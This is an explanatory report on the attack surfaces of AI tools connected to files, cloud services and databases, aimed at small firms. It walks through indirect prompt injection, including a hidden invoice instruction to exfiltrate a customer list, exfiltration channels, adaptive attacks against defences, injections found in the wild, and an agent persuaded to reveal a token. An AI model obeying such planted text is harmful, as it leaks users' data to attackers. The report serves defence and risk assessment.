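# Attack surface analysis of AI tool integrations with local files, cloud services and internal databases

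## The parts of an AI integration and the meaning of attack surface

An AI tool is a product, built on a language model, that can read data or take actions for a user. Examples include chat assistants, desktop agents and coding agents. Without a link to a firm's systems, a tool has only the data that someone types or pastes into it, so firms connect it to their files, mail, cloud drives and databases. Each connection joins one AI tool to one data source and has its own credential, permissions and connector, which is the software that carries requests to the source and data back to the tool.

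Attack surface analysis is a software security method for listing and comparing the ways an attacker could get into a system and do damage, so that the owner knows which to close first. Researchers developed it in the 2000s for operating systems and server software. It applies fairly well to AI integrations until a language model starts reading text.

### One request, followed through every part

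Suppose a bookkeeper at a thirty-person firm types into a chat assistant: "summarise this week's invoices in the shared drive."

Before the bookkeeper typed anything, the assistant had fetched a list of tools from each connector. A tool is a single operation, such as searching a folder or reading a file, and each entry in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the application merges the lists from all its connectors into one registry for the model. The descriptions become part of the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it decides what to do next. The context also includes the assistant's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the bookkeeper's sentence.

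The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the drive itself. Instead it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and gives a folder and a date. The assistant intercepts the call, finds the connector that offers the tool, may ask the bookkeeper to approve, and passes the call on. The connector translates the call into the drive's own format and attaches a credential. The drive checks the credential and returns, say, twelve file names. The drive never receives the bookkeeper's question, so it cannot check whether the search helps answer it.

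The file names go into the context. The model then issues calls to read the files, which adds the text of twelve invoices. After that, the model writes the summary, and the assistant displays it. By this stage the context contains text from twelve outside companies alongside the bookkeeper's instruction.

This example follows the design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for finding and calling connectors that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, developers wrote a separate link for every service, each with its own login and error handling, or relied on plugins that worked on only one platform (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the AI tool itself, which holds the full conversation and handles the user's consent.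 The server is the connector. The client is a component inside the host that talks to exactly one server. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to look into other servers. This keeps connectors separate, but the host still gathers what they return into one context.

Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version of the standard in July. This version drops sessions, so every request now carries all the information a server needs to handle it.

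### The forms a connection takes

The AI tool could retrieve the same invoices for the bookkeeper in several ways. For security, these differ mainly in where the connector runs and who holds the credential.

| Form of connection | Where the connector runs | Where the credential usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in connector from the AI supplier | The AI supplier's servers | With the AI supplier |
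| Remote MCP server | The servers of whoever publishes it | With the AI tool, and often a second one with the publisher |
| Local MCP server | The user's computer | In a settings file or environment variable on that computer |
| Desktop or coding agent | The user's computer | Often no separate one: the agent works with the user's own rights |
| Browser extension | The user's browser | In the sites where the user is already logged in |
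| Automation platform | The platform's servers | With the platform, one for each linked service |

These forms overlap. A desktop agent is often also the host for several local MCP servers, and a supplier's built-in connector may be a remote MCP server with a simpler interface. Some forms are also harder for the firm to see than others. If the shared drive synchronises to the bookkeeper's laptop, a desktop agent can read the invoices from the local folder, and the drive's list of connected applications will not show this because the agent never connected to the drive. Nor will the list show a browser extension that reads the page on screen.

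The other forms of integration mostly act when a person asks for something, but an automation platform such as Zapier can run whenever a new file arrives, with nobody watching.

### Grants, tokens and scopes

Most cloud connections get their credential through OAuth, a standard that lets an outside application use someone's account without receiving the password. OAuth involves four parties. The resource owner is the person whose account is being accessed, here the bookkeeper. The client is the application requesting access, here the chat assistant. The resource server holds the data; in MCP, this is the MCP server. The authorization server checks who the person is and issues the credentials.

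*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant fetching a board presentation from a company file store, a case very close to the invoice example. The assistant's first request carries no credential, so the file store refuses it and directs the assistant to the authorization server that the store trusts. The assistant opens that server's page in the user's browser, where the user logs in, reads what access the assistant is requesting and approves it. This approval is the OAuth grant. The authorization server returns a short code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token, the secret string that proves the grant. The assistant then attaches the token to every later request.

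The user consents once, when approving the grant. As Dissanayaka points out, the application may then act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Many authorization servers also issue a refresh token that lets the application obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire, so a grant that someone approved during a free trial in March can still work in December.

The scope sets what a token allows. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives files:read and files:write as examples. If the assistant tries to change a file with a read-only token, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the assistant can send the user back to approve more. The client should then request the old and new scopes together so that it does not lose earlier permissions. Permissions therefore build up, and nothing in this procedure removes them. If a server does not state which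 scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The specification intends that list to be minimal, but whether it is depends on the server's developer.

Scopes are also coarser than they sound. They commonly specify a kind of action, while the account's existing permissions determine which files are covered. A bookkeeper who grants access for invoices therefore also grants access to the payroll folder if their account can open it.

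An access token is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it. MCP limits this by tying each token to one named server and requiring servers to reject tokens issued for any other. A dishonest server therefore cannot use a token it receives at another server. The rule does not stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was issued for. Model Context Protocol (2026) says such requests "appear legitimate to resource servers".

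Two exceptions matter in practice. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the standard without checking any authorization. Under the standard, local servers should also skip the authorization procedure and take their credentials from the environment, which means a password or key stored on the user's computer.

### What an attack surface is

The idea began with Michael Howard at Microsoft, who listed 17 features of Windows that attackers could exploit, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing extended the list to 20 and used it to compare versions of Windows. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University then turned the informal list into a definition that applies to any software.

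*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines the attack surface as the subset of a system's resources that an attacker can use to cause damage. It sorts these resources into three sets, written ⟨M, C, I⟩. M contains the entry and exit points, C contains the channels, and I contains the untrusted data items. To apply this to the bookkeeper's request, we can treat the assistant and its connector as the system and the shared drive as part of its surroundings.

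| Term | Definition | In the invoice request |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A function that receives data from outside the system | The chat box; the function that reads a file from the drive |
| Exit point | A function that sends data out of the system | The search request to the drive; the displayed summary; any tool that writes a file or sends mail |
| Channel | A means by which an outside party communicates with the system | The web connection to the drive or to a remote connector |
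| Untrusted data item | A stored item that an entry point reads or an exit point writes | The invoices and their file names; the connector's settings file |

The definition includes indirect entry points. A function that has no direct contact with the outside world still counts if it receives data from one that does. The step that hands invoice text to the model is an example. The definition also treats a stored item as untrusted because of where it is stored, whatever it contains. It is based on an attacker who shares the data store with the system, so an invoice from a supplier of twenty years is as untrusted as one from a stranger.

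The formal definition of an exit point also covers more than a firm usually worries about. A search request to the firm's own drive counts because it sends data out of the assistant, but no outsider can read the data there. The exits that matter most for theft send data where an outsider can read it, such as outgoing emails and requests to a web address the attacker controls.

These items are not equally dangerous, so counting them would mislead. Manadhata and colleagues weight each item by the ratio of its damage potential (the harm an attacker can do by using it) to effort (the work of gaining the access rights needed to use it). Adding the ratios within each set gives separate totals for M, C and I.

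Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, give a worked example from SAP business software. A function takes two input parameters, worth 35 points each, and makes three calls to other systems, worth 1 point each. Its damage potential is 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. If anyone with any account can call the function, the effort value is 1 and the ratio of damage potential to effort is 73. If only the platform's own components can call it, the effort value is 18 and the ratio falls to about 4, even though the code is identical.

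The same reasoning applies to the shared drive. Suppose suppliers email invoices to a public address, and an automatic rule saves the attachments in the folder the assistant reads. An attacker then needs to send only one email to put a file there. If the folder instead holds only files the bookkeeper has checked and saved by hand, the attacker must first deceive the bookkeeper or steal an account. This reduces the exposure considerably, even though the assistant, its token and its scope are unchanged.

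The point values are not very reliable. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing derived them from SAP's internal severity ratings and used a sensitivity analysis to help space them, and a different choice would give different totals. The measure is suited to comparing similar systems, or one system before and after a change. It does not measure the number of bugs, since well-written code can have a large attack surface. It also counts technical damage, such as control of an administrator's account, while an owner cares about money and customers. For a small firm, the useful part of the method is asking two questions about every connection: how much harm could someone do through it, and how hard would it be to get that far?

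### Where the definition stops fitting

Howard, Pincus and Wing describe how a typical worm or virus works. The attacker sends a program inside a carrier, such as an email, then software on the target machine extracts the program and an interpreter runs it. The last step matters most, because data is executed only where an interpreter treats it as commands. Ordinary software has a limited number of these places, and a careful engineer can list, restrict or disable them. A PDF viewer, for example, has no component that follows instructions written in ordinary language, so a sentence in an invoice has no effect on it.

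A language model has no such dividing line. The bookkeeper's request, the tool descriptions and the invoices all reach it as text, and it chooses the next tool call based on all of them. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, contrast MCP, where the model determines the sequence of calls from whatever is in its context, with ordinary programming interfaces, where a developer's code fixes the sequence in advance. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in an invoice and the model may follow it, which is known as indirect prompt injection.

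This undermines the ratio in two places. Manadhata and colleagues estimate the damage potential of a stored item from its type, reasoning that a file can contain executable code and a registry entry cannot. The type hardly matters for a model, because a calendar title or a spreadsheet cell can hold an instruction as well as a file can.

They also estimate a function's damage potential from its own privilege. By that rule, a connector that can only read invoices would score low. But if the assistant can also send mail through a second connection, text arriving through the invoice connector can lead to an outgoing message. The relevant privilege is therefore everything the AI tool can do while the text is in its context. Scoring each connection separately would miss the danger of combining two that look harmless alone.

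Manadhata and colleagues found entry points by analysing source code, but even for conventional mail servers they could not trace the indirect ones automatically, so their totals were too low. In an AI tool, no source code records the path from an invoice to a sent email, because the path runs through the model. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) therefore require operators to assume the worst case, that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is the right assumption for an inventory, because nobody can tell beforehand which instruction will succeed. It does overstate the danger of a single hidden instruction, since models ignore many of them and an AI tool can ask its user before it acts.

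### The three ways a connection fails

A connection can fail through the content it carries, the credential it holds or the software that runs it.

An attack can come through content, as when a supplier's invoice contains text that redirects the assistant. It succeeds even though every part works as designed: the token is valid, the connector has no bug, and the drive returns the correct file. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the model.

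In a credential failure, the attacker does not need the AI tool. Someone who copies the access token from a laptop or a supplier's servers can send requests directly to the drive and download the invoices and anything else in the token's scope. The model is not involved, so improving its behaviour would not help.

Software failures are the most familiar of the three. The connector might have a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine, or its publisher might issue an update that secretly copies each invoice elsewhere. Connectors are new programs, often written quickly by small teams, and they handle both the data and the credential.

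Dehghantanha and Homayoun list eight attack vectors, most of which fit into these three categories. Poisoned documents and poisoned memory are content problems, over-broad tokens are a credential problem, and weak tool interfaces and compromised suppliers are software problems. Using three categories is helpful because each kind of failure has a different remedy, and usually a different person applies it. The firm decides which folders an assistant may read. It can revoke a token itself, but it cannot protect the copy on a supplier's servers. If a connector has a flaw, the firm has to wait for the author's patch or disconnect it.

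Real incidents mix them. A flaw in a connector can expose the token, and hidden text can lead an agent to print a password it found in a settings file.

### What is different in a small firm

Official figures suggest that a large minority of small firms use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in the six months to early May 2026. The share was 32% among firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. In November 2025, the bureau changed its question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, so comparing these figures with older ones would exaggerate the growth.

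The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had at least one security practice for the risks AI brings. The interviews took place between August and December 2025.

Neither figure measures the number of connections, since a firm that uses a chatbot to polish letters and a firm whose assistant can read every mailbox both answer yes. The surveys also rely on one respondent per firm, who may not know what colleagues have linked to their accounts. Small firms could have many more connections than these percentages suggest, and there seems to be no good official estimate of the number.

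Small and medium-sized businesses (SMBs), here those with up to about 250 staff, differ from large companies in ways that affect the ratio. A typical SMB keeps its mail, documents, calendar and chat with a single cloud supplier, under one login per person. One grant on the owner's account may therefore reach nearly everything the firm has in writing, which raises the damage potential.

Users tend to leave default settings unchanged. Howard, Pincus and Wing give an example from Windows, where the web server software that greatly enlarged the attack surface was optional in Windows NT 4.0 but enabled by default in Windows 2000. Few SMBs examine such settings closely when they buy software. In the British survey, 22% of businesses took security into account to a large extent when purchasing software, while 38% did not treat it as a major concern because they bought from established companies.

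Staff also make connections themselves. Unless an administrator has restricted it, an employee can approve an OAuth grant in under a minute, without a purchase order or asking anyone. Each grant may bring in another company that stores a token giving access to the firm's data. Only 22% of small businesses in the survey, and 12% of those with fewer than ten staff, had reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

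Finally, the person who could see all this often works outside the firm. DSIT and Home Office found that 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium ones used an outside security provider. In small firms, the person most responsible for security was most often a general office manager, and very few firms had anyone in a dedicated IT role. One small-business chief executive told the interviewers that the IT provider "has the final say in control". The provider often holds the administrator's login, which in many cloud services can be used to approve an application for every employee at once and to list the access that employees have granted. The contract determines whether anyone at the provider checks that list, and many contracts date from before the firm had any AI tools to connect.

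## How text in a connected source can take control of an AI tool

Indirect prompt injection has four steps, and the attacker carries out only the first. The attacker, an outsider, writes text in a place that an AI tool reads. Later, while doing an ordinary task for a user, the tool retrieves that text. The text enters the context next to the user's request, and the model acts on the text.

In the invoice example, the attacker emails a bill for printer toner to the firm's public address, and the automatic rule saves it in the shared folder. Under the total, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph of instructions for any AI reader to find the customer list and send it to an outside address. On Friday the bookkeeper asks for the weekly summary, and the connector fetches the toner bill with the other files. The white letters are invisible on screen, but the connector returns them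 as ordinary text. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it writes one call to search the drive for the customer list and another to email it to the outside address. Then it finishes the summary, and the bookkeeper sees nothing unusual.

An attacker does not need to know who the victim is. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every AI tool that summarises it. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may also work without any direct input from the user. This is a particular concern for automations that process each new attachment.

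An attacker can plant instructions anywhere an outsider can write. In a small firm, that includes the inbox, a calendar that accepts invitations, the enquiry form on the website, job applicants' CVs and any document shared with a client. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count website contributors as well as site owners among those who can embed instructions, so a comment under a respectable article could be enough.

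### Why the model cannot keep data and instructions apart

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar problem that programmers have dealt with before. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. In a SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a fragment of SQL into a box meant for, say, a surname. If the website's program pastes the entry straight into a command, the database runs the fragment. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the two attacks have the same underlying problem.

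David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. The disagreement is mostly about prevention. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program gives the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the user's input, such as a surname, separately. The database has already settled what the command does, so the input cannot change it.

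A language model has no such gap, because it predicts each new token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the request and the invoices. A developer can put tags around the invoice, tell the model that everything inside them is data, or train it to give priority to the user's instructions. These measures lower the chance of a successful attack, but the tags and the warning are text in the same sequence, and training only makes some responses more likely than others. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

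David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone can fix it completely. David C advises assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. If a firm cannot accept the risk that remains after other precautions, it may have to do the job without a language model.

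This argument rests on how present models work, and David C presents the lack of a complete fix as likely rather than proven. It also applies only to the model. Ordinary code around the model can refuse to send mail to unknown addresses whatever the model writes, and text in an invoice has no effect on that code.

### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction can only make an AI tool do what the tool is already able to do. Willison lists three conditions for data theft, together called the "lethal trifecta": the tool has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. If any condition is missing, the theft fails even when the model follows the injected instruction. The tool's owner can therefore check for these conditions without knowing how well a particular model resists injection.

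The conditions for an attack can come from different connections. Suppose a firm links its assistant to the inbox for website enquiries, to the accounts database and to a connector that opens web pages. Strangers can write to the inbox, but it holds little of value. Only staff can write to the database, which holds customer balances. The web connector has no access to the firm's data. Each request for access looks reasonable when someone approves it. In one conversation, though, an enquiry can contain an instruction that makes the assistant read balances from the database and send them out through the web connector.

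PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated a combination of this kind in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. According to Willison, a web page that looked like a technical guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The model followed them, collecting credentials and code from files in the user's workspace and using a browser agent to send both to a malicious site.

A single connector can meet all three conditions. Willison gives the example of the official MCP server from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The server could read public problem reports, which anyone can file, as well as the user's private code. It could also propose changes to public projects, where outsiders could see them.

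Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such thefts between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. They cannot do the same when a customer combines connectors from several companies, because no single supplier controls every route.

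Willison therefore tells users to avoid the combination. This is hard to do with email, because a normal mailbox contains private data, accepts text from strangers and sends messages. An assistant with full access to a mailbox meets all three conditions without any other tool.

The three conditions also don't cover damage other than theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete a folder or change a supplier's bank details doesn't need private data or a way to get data out.

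### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's list to cover some of this damage. It lists three properties an agent can have: the ability to (A) process untrustworthy input, (B) reach sensitive systems or private data, and (C) communicate externally or change state, for example by deleting a file, paying a bill or editing a record. Meta says an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session until developers can reliably detect injections. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions.

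Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing an instruction to forward the inbox's contents. The developer can prevent the theft by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or by keeping it away from real mail and other sensitive data, which removes B. To restrict C, the developer can let the assistant write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. It might search the open web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. By the rule's logic, it should also lose its ability to change things at that point, since a hostile instruction from the web may still be in its context.

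The rule works less well when the owner defines "sensitive" too narrowly. For example, an assistant might read public enquiries and be able to edit the price list on a firm's website. It has A and C, but the owner may decide that B does not apply because the price list is public. An attacker could still set every price to one pound. It is safer to count a system as sensitive if a wrong change would hurt the firm, even if the system contains nothing secret.

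An agent with only A and B can still cause trouble by giving a false answer. Hidden text in an invoice might lead the assistant to report the attacker's bank account instead of the supplier's. The assistant has not sent or changed anything, but the bookkeeper reads the summary and pays the wrong person. Meta's rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta counts among "lower consequence" outcomes. For a thirty-person firm, however, one diverted payment could easily cost more than a leaked folder.

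Approval can fail because, as Meta acknowledges, people click through warnings without reading them. Trusted senders can lose control of their accounts or forward a stranger's message in good faith. The limit to one session also works only if nothing carries over to the next. If an assistant saves notes about its user, or writes a file that it later rereads, an instruction from one session can take effect in a later one.

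### The ways data can get out

Willison describes the ways a tool can communicate as "almost limitless", but they fall into a few classes.

| Exit | How the data leaves | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched images and links | The model puts data in a web address in its reply, and a request for that address delivers the data | Nothing for an image that loads automatically; click, for a link |
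| Tool-call arguments | The model puts data in a search query, a form field or the address of a page to open | Nothing, unless the AI tool asks for approval |
| Messages and shared files | The model sends an email or invitation, or saves a file where an outsider can read it | Nothing, unless the AI tool asks for approval |
| Code execution | The model writes and runs a program that contacts an outside server | Nothing, unless the AI tool asks for approval or blocks network access |
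| Background services | The model puts a link in an internal message or document, and a preview generator or security scanner opens it | Nothing |

An image can leak data through its web address. Whoever writes the address chooses the text after the domain name, and the server at that domain can record it. If the model writes an image address that points to an attacker's server and ends with a customer's name and balance, the chat window sends both to that server when it requests the image. The attacker can then read them in the server's log. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an image that loaded automatically. One address holds only a limited amount of text, but a password or the key figures from a contract fit easily.

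Tool-call arguments can carry data out even when the tool only reads, which makes them easy to overlook. A web search sends the query to the search company, and a connector that opens web pages sends the full address to whoever runs the page. Data can therefore still leave if the owner turns off "send email" but leaves web browsing on. Code execution provides more ways out than either, since a program can usually use any network route available to the computer it runs on.

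An AI tool with no permission to contact the internet can still cause a request to an attacker's server by posting a link in a staff channel. Many chat services open each posted link to show a preview. The request then comes from the chat service, so blocking the AI tool's own web access does not stop it. Some mail filters create the same risk because they open links to check for malware.

### How often the attacks succeed

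*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to get agents running on 13 models to carry out harmful actions without the user noticing. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker can sometimes reuse the same strategy against different products.

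Newer models resist these attacks better. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its competitions and ran them against models that those competitions had not targeted. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, the attacks' success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% when the attacker had one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The Claude models ran without their protections against injection. Among other developers' models, the most resistant was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, in which its own models did best. For a firm, the differences between models matter more than which one did best, because the same hidden text could be nearly harmless to one AI tool and quite dangerous to another.

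Gray Swan had collected these attacks beforehand, but a real attacker can look at what failed and try something else, which changes the results a great deal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed a batch of attacks, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to produce the next batch. The team also recruited more than 500 people to attack the defences by hand.

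Two of these defences change only the wording around the untrusted text. Spotlighting marks parts of the text with special characters so that the model can distinguish them, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but above 95% for both defences with an adaptive search. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their developers had mostly reported failure rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could fail at all, so their percentages do not measure how much effort an ordinary criminal would need.

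Anthropic's report describes two tests in which Gray Swan attacked Claude Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The first test used an automated, adaptive attacker called Shade, and 2.68% of attempts succeeded without added defences. The second used a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of attempts succeeded.

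The results for Fable 5.1 depend just as much on the test:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, defences off | Successful attempts, defences on | Scenarios with any success, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
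| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The defences in these tests include a check of what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browsing, Anthropic added another check that can block dangerous tool calls.

The coding figures probably overstate the risk for most firms. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. The browsing result may understate the risk, because Anthropic's red team developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer model.

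In the coding tests, a filter meant to stop people using Fable 5.1 for hacking passed many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger attacker came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But customers' risk depends on the whole product, and a firm that pays for the newest model may not know when an older one is handling its files.

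Fixed tests also become outdated. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, after the reported test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun to include answers from fallback models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the common robustness tests had become too easy to reveal much about the company's latest models, so it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

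Coding tests may also be a poor guide to office work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells services for assessing AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that those risks exist.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

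A low success rate protects a firm less than it seems if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance over a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it rises to about 63% again if the attacker makes a thousand attempts.

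Real attempts are not fully independent. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer with a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 85% by the tenth. In the tests it was 78.6% after 200 attempts, and 57.1% with safeguards on. Apparently, every attack failed on some tasks, while on others an early attempt succeeded. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the risk to a well-protected task, and an average can hide a task on which attacks almost always succeed.

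The calculation is simpler for an attacker who does not care which firm falls victim. If someone sends one hostile email to a thousand firms whose assistants will read it, and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. Willison similarly argues that catching 95% of attacks, as some vendors promise, is a failing grade in web application security.

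Models do not respond identically every time, so a hostile file left in a firm's shared folder may work on a later reading even if it failed earlier, without the attacker sending anything new. Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works.

### What researchers have found on the open web

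To find out what prompt injection attackers were trying outside the laboratory, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, then used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection.

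Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI tool to change its tone. Some site owners used injections to seek better summaries of their pages, others to get AI tools to recommend their business, and others to keep AI tools away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files from the user's machine. Most of these attempts were crude, and few used the methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

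Google's detections in the malicious category also rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the increase could represent many new attacks or very few. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, since AI tools can now do more for an attacker and automation has made attacks cheaper.

In the same month, the security company Forcepoint published a more alarming account, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten injections on live websites. One gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another tried to delete what seemed to be a backup folder, and a third was meant to obtain a secret access key. The attackers hid some of the text in page comments, in nearly transparent one-pixel type and in labels meant for screen readers, but the deletion command was in plain view.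 Sewani concludes that attackers are using the technique and that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools.

The examples support the more modest conclusion that people are publishing instructions aimed at AI tools. One page asked for a poem about corn, and another for the word "cows" in summaries. The page that requested the access key also mentioned a "flag", the usual prize in hacking contests, which suggests a puzzle or an exercise. The payment instruction is harder to dismiss, but Sewani does not report that any AI tool carried it out. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes attacks on live sites as active. It lists 22 techniques and reports a case in which a page tried to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and Google's larger search suggests that skilled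 and harmful instructions were still rare in early 2026.

None of these searches covers the sources that matter most to a small firm. Common Crawl omits private mail, most social media and anything behind a login. An attacker who wanted one company's customer list would more likely send the company an invoice containing instructions for its AI tool, and web crawlers would not collect that invoice.

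## Local files and desktop AI tools

Suppose the bookkeeper saves that invoice to a laptop and opens it with a desktop agent instead of the chat assistant. An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the person who started it, so the agent can open any file the bookkeeper can. Those files include the firm's documents, old downloads, folders synced with the cloud drive, and the settings of other programs. If the agent can run commands, it can also install software and delete files. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit software security group, treats a hijacked agent with a developer's full permissions as equivalent to a compromised workstation.

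IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* describes an extreme test by Okta, which sells login systems. Okta's researchers gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent controlled through chat apps, full access to a computer, including Apple's password store. They then played an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account but never touched the computer itself. After some persuasion, the agent displayed an access token in a window on the computer. The researchers reset the agent, which erased its record of the earlier steps, and asked for a screenshot, which brought the token into the Telegram chat.

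Most desktop AI tools have built-in barriers between any one document and the rest of the disk. They may limit the agent to certain folders, ask the user to approve its actions, or run it in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access regardless of the model's output.

### Folder limits

Anthropic publishes a filesystem server as a reference example of an MCP server. The user lists the folders the server may open, and the server checks each requested path against that list. Beber, working for the security company Cymulate, found two flaws in this check in March 2025 and describes them in *EscapeRoute*.

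The first flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-53110, arose because the server checked only whether a requested path began with an allowed one. If /Shared/Clients was on the list, the server would also open /Shared/Clients-confidential. It should have checked that the path either ended after the allowed name or continued with a slash. The flaw exposed only neighbouring folders whose names began with the allowed folder's name, but office staff create such names whenever they add a year or the word "private" to an old one.

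The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, gave access to files anywhere on the disk. It involved a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else, so a program that opens the link gets the other file. The server looked up where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed folders. But the error-handling code was written for files that did not exist yet, so it checked only the folder containing the link. That folder was allowed, so the server approved the request. Beber used this flaw to read a protected system file and to write a file that made macOS start a chosen program at the next login.

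Beber created the link from a less privileged account on the same computer. An outsider would have to deliver the link some other way, perhaps inside a downloaded project, and then get the model to request it. Anthropic fixed both flaws on 1 July 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) advise anyone running an older version of the connector to upgrade to version 2025.7.1.

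### Approval prompts

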